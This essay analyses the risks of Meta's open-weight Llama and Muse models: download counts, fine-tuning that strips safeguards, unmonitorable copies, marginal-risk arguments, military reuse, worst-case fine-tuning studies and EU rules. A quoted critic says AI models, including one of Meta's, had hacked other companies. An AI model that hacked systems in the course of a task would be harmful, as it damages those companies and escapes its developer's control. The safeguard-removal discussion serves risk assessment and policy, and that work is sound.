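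Llama's following also did not guarantee an audience for Meta's next open-weight models. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which Meta released under the Apache licence, had 1.25 million downloads when Hugging Face published its autumn report, according to 凤凰网. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million. Both were recent releases, and more developers may yet adopt Meta's model, but they were choosing it on its merits against many free alternatives.

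## What the figure adds to the debate over risks

Meta can take a Llama model off its website or end a user's licence, but it cannot delete weights that people have already downloaded or monitor how they use the model on their own computers. Users can also fine-tune the model, which can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. A developer who learned that criminals were using an altered copy would have no technical way to stop them.

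The concern is mainly with the copies people download, which is why a billion downloads can sound alarming. It applies less to hosted copies, because the cloud company can watch for abuse and close accounts.

### Does the number of downloads matter?

No published study seems to have measured how misuse changes with the number of downloads, so any estimate has to come from reasoning about who downloads models and what they do with them. The effect of more downloads on misuse depends heavily on the kind of harm.

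A group that wanted a model's help with a biological weapon would need only one copy. Once a few hundred strangers have the weights, the group can probably find them even if the developer withdraws the model, and the billionth download doesn't make that any easier. Selecting the first users carefully doesn't help much if one of them shares the files. Meta granted access to the first Llama case by case, but the weights were circulating online about a week later, as Vincent reported in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023).

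The download total is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk because the smallest models get many times more downloads than the largest, which are the most likely to help a serious attacker. A very capable model with 5,000 downloads could therefore pose a greater risk of catastrophe than a phone-sized model with 100 million.

Wide distribution matters more when many products share a flaw. Suppose a popular Llama model tends to write code with a particular security hole. Models fine-tuned from it may well do the same, and an attacker who noticed could look for the hole in thousands of programs. The damage would grow with the number of products built on the model, but repeated downloads by automated tests would not add to it.

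Released models are also hard to correct. Meta can publish a repaired version, and software that checks the Hub for updates may fetch it. But a volunteer's quantized copy stays unchanged until someone converts the model again, and a bank that copied the weights to its own servers may never check for updates. Old versions can stay in use for years, as the continuing downloads of Llama 2 suggest.

Popularity probably also increases casual misuse. Someone who wants to harass a classmate or run a small fraud may lack the skill or patience to alter a model, but might use an altered version that runs in an ordinary app. More people make such versions of popular models, and more apps run them. The download total is at least a rough sign of this problem, although a count of people using altered versions would be far better.

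### The arguments for and against release

Zuckerberg set out Meta's safety case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models should be safer against accidental harm because many people can examine them. Wide distribution helps under this argument because more users will find more flaws, though finding a flaw does not repair the copies already in use.

The letter's argument about deliberate harm relied on a balance of power. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes its central claim that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. That is plausible for spam or online fraud, where a large company can run detection that fraudsters can't evade. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a government with a thousand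 times an attacker's computing power would still need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

Zuckerberg also wrote that any assessment of harm should start from what people can already find with a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had developed this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and information. Their framework has six steps:

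1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found most of the studies incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model can write a persuasive phishing email without establishing whether writing the email was ever the hard part, given that email filters and browser warnings stop many attacks. In two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

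Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the result depends on the baseline. If each developer compares a new model with the open models already available, a series of small increases can add up to a large one, even though no single release seems dangerous. Widely used models like Llama become part of the baseline for the next release. Comparing each model with the world before language models avoids this problem, but a developer may then have to withhold a model that gives attackers no capability they don't already have.

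The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, took a similar view in its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open-weight models of the time or to rule out restricting future ones. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew. Download counts could be one input to such monitoring because they are easy to collect, but they measure how widely models have spread, not the harm they cause.

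The NTIA's approach works best if warning signs appear before a dangerous release. If they appear afterwards, the government can't recall the model, though it can restrict later ones. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues gave this reason for more caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that for some highly capable models the risks of release may outweigh the benefits, and that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. Their proposal wouldn't affect most models, but it would leave some power over research with the companies that decide who gets access, which is one of the things supporters of open release want to avoid.

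### Llama in Chinese military research

In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), published four months before the billion-download announcement, Pomfret and Pang of Reuters described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering military intelligence and answering questions about it. They wrote that ChatBIT reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether the tool had been put into service.

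Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

Both parts of the reply seem right, but the first is not very reassuring, because Meta could prohibit the use but had no way to detect or stop it, and the researchers needed only one download. The second part is a fairly good marginal-risk argument, since Chinese developers had capable models of their own and soon overtook Llama. The case is strong evidence that Meta lacked control over its weights, but it does little to show that releasing them made the Chinese army more dangerous.

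### Newer evidence

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and published a study of the worst that someone could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

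This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, since an attacker would remove the refusals. The result will still become outdated, because the study measured what OpenAI could get out of the model with the tools of mid-2025, and an attacker can keep the same weights and combine them with better tools years later. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the comparison with other open models has the moving baseline described above.

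For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried instead to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. When trained further on up to 300 million tokens of such text, they were also more than ten times as resistant to regaining the knowledge as models protected by the usual methods applied after training.

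Filtering suits widely distributed models because the protection is in the weights from the start and passes to every copy, including those that nobody updates. Its main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, such as through a search tool. It would probably work less well against cyberattacks, because the skills involved overlap so much with ordinary programming.

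The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, reviews existing research. It credits open-weight models with large benefits for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. It also concludes that developers cannot recall these models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when they run outside monitored services. None of these conclusions depends on how many times a model has been downloaded.

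### Reach in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats reach as a possible sign of risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria by which the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Most of the criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and capabilities. But the annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union, and it includes the number of registered end users as a separate criterion.

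Meta's download total cannot be compared directly with the threshold of 10,000 business users in Europe, although it is 100,000 times larger. The total is not broken down by country, a download need not come from a business, and the number of downloads is not the number of users. People who use a derivative of Llama may not have registered with anyone. Llama may well have passed the threshold, but Meta would need to count registered organisations by country to establish this. It could start with its records of licence approvals.

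Reach hardly matters for the largest Llama model, because the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The reach criteria could matter more for small models, which fall below that limit but account for most downloads.

The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Models designated as carrying systemic risk must meet the full requirements whatever their licence, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

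### Meta's own policy

In February 2025, the month before the announcement, Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework, which commits it to assessing models for catastrophic risks. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, if a model gives significant help towards a catastrophe, Meta must reduce that risk before releasing it. If Meta can't, and the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, it must stop development. The post criticises the commitments as very general, the threshold for cyberattacks as very high and the planned safeguards as unpromising.

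In July 2025, four months after the billion-download announcement, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious about openness. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He concluded that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Engadget thought he was preparing to make Meta much less open.

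Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta released it in April 2026 inside its own assistant, with a private API preview for selected partners, and said it hoped to open later versions, Fortune (2026) reported. The DeepLearning.AI article *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

Meta's tests gave it a safety reason to keep Muse Spark's weights private, whether or not that was why it did so. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. With safeguards, the deployed system refused 98% of requests in one test of biological risk. Meta also relied on systems that detect persistent malicious users and track their behaviour over time, which don't work on downloaded copies. A companion article,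 Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), explains that the company monitors live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive. This reasoning also counts against releasing weights, since a developer can't monitor downloaded copies for dangers its tests missed.

Meta's revised *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published alongside the model, does address the difference. It has testers of a closed model assume an attacker who can only send the model requests. For an open-weight release, they must also assume an attacker who can retrain it, and they must train the model themselves to estimate the most it could do. The framework covers only harms that people could not already cause without general-purpose AI. This is a marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so Meta can't exclude a harm just because a rival's model already makes it possible. But the new version is vaguer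 about when development must stop. Meta may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and it decides what is acceptable.

Meta returned to releasing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that quantization and other methods cut the memory it needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and the framework permits release at that level without special safeguards against catastrophe.

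On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay defending open models. He was more worried about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks that others raise, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) collected responses. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, partly because people need it to defend electronic systems against AI-assisted hacking. But Lane objected that if everyone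 used Meta's models, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit.

Aguirre's objection applies to closed models as well as open ones, and a pause would stop both. Lane's objection is more relevant to the download figure. A billion downloads of one company's models spread access to AI, but that company still chooses what to release and when.

In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. It was probably based on Muse Spark 1.2, which Zuckerberg had promised in August to open and which Nolan describes as Meta's most advanced model at the time. The release was a bigger step than Glimmer because of the series' safety record. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out that, before safeguards, the model posed a "high risk" in both the chemical and biological field and cybersecurity.

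Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives two safety grounds for the release: the model received extra safety training because its weights would be public, and it met the framework's thresholds. The announcement does not explain how a close relative of a possibly high-risk model met them. Fuller tests may have ruled out the danger, or the safeguards may have survived retraining. The difference matters because safety training that users can undo gives little protection once the weights are public. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". A late report is a minor fault for a closed model, but Meta could no longer withdraw these weights if outside experts found a serious error.

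Few people can run Muse Spark Open at home, since even Meta's desktop version needs two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. But several companies host it, and a well-funded group could run it privately. It deserves more scrutiny than Glimmer, even though it will probably have far fewer downloads.

Meta kept an even more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. This is close to the position of those who want limits on only the most capable models, and it is in tension with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Wang also expected and welcomed the use of Muse Spark Open by Chinese developers, though Meta still has no way to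 ensure that none of them work for the Chinese army.
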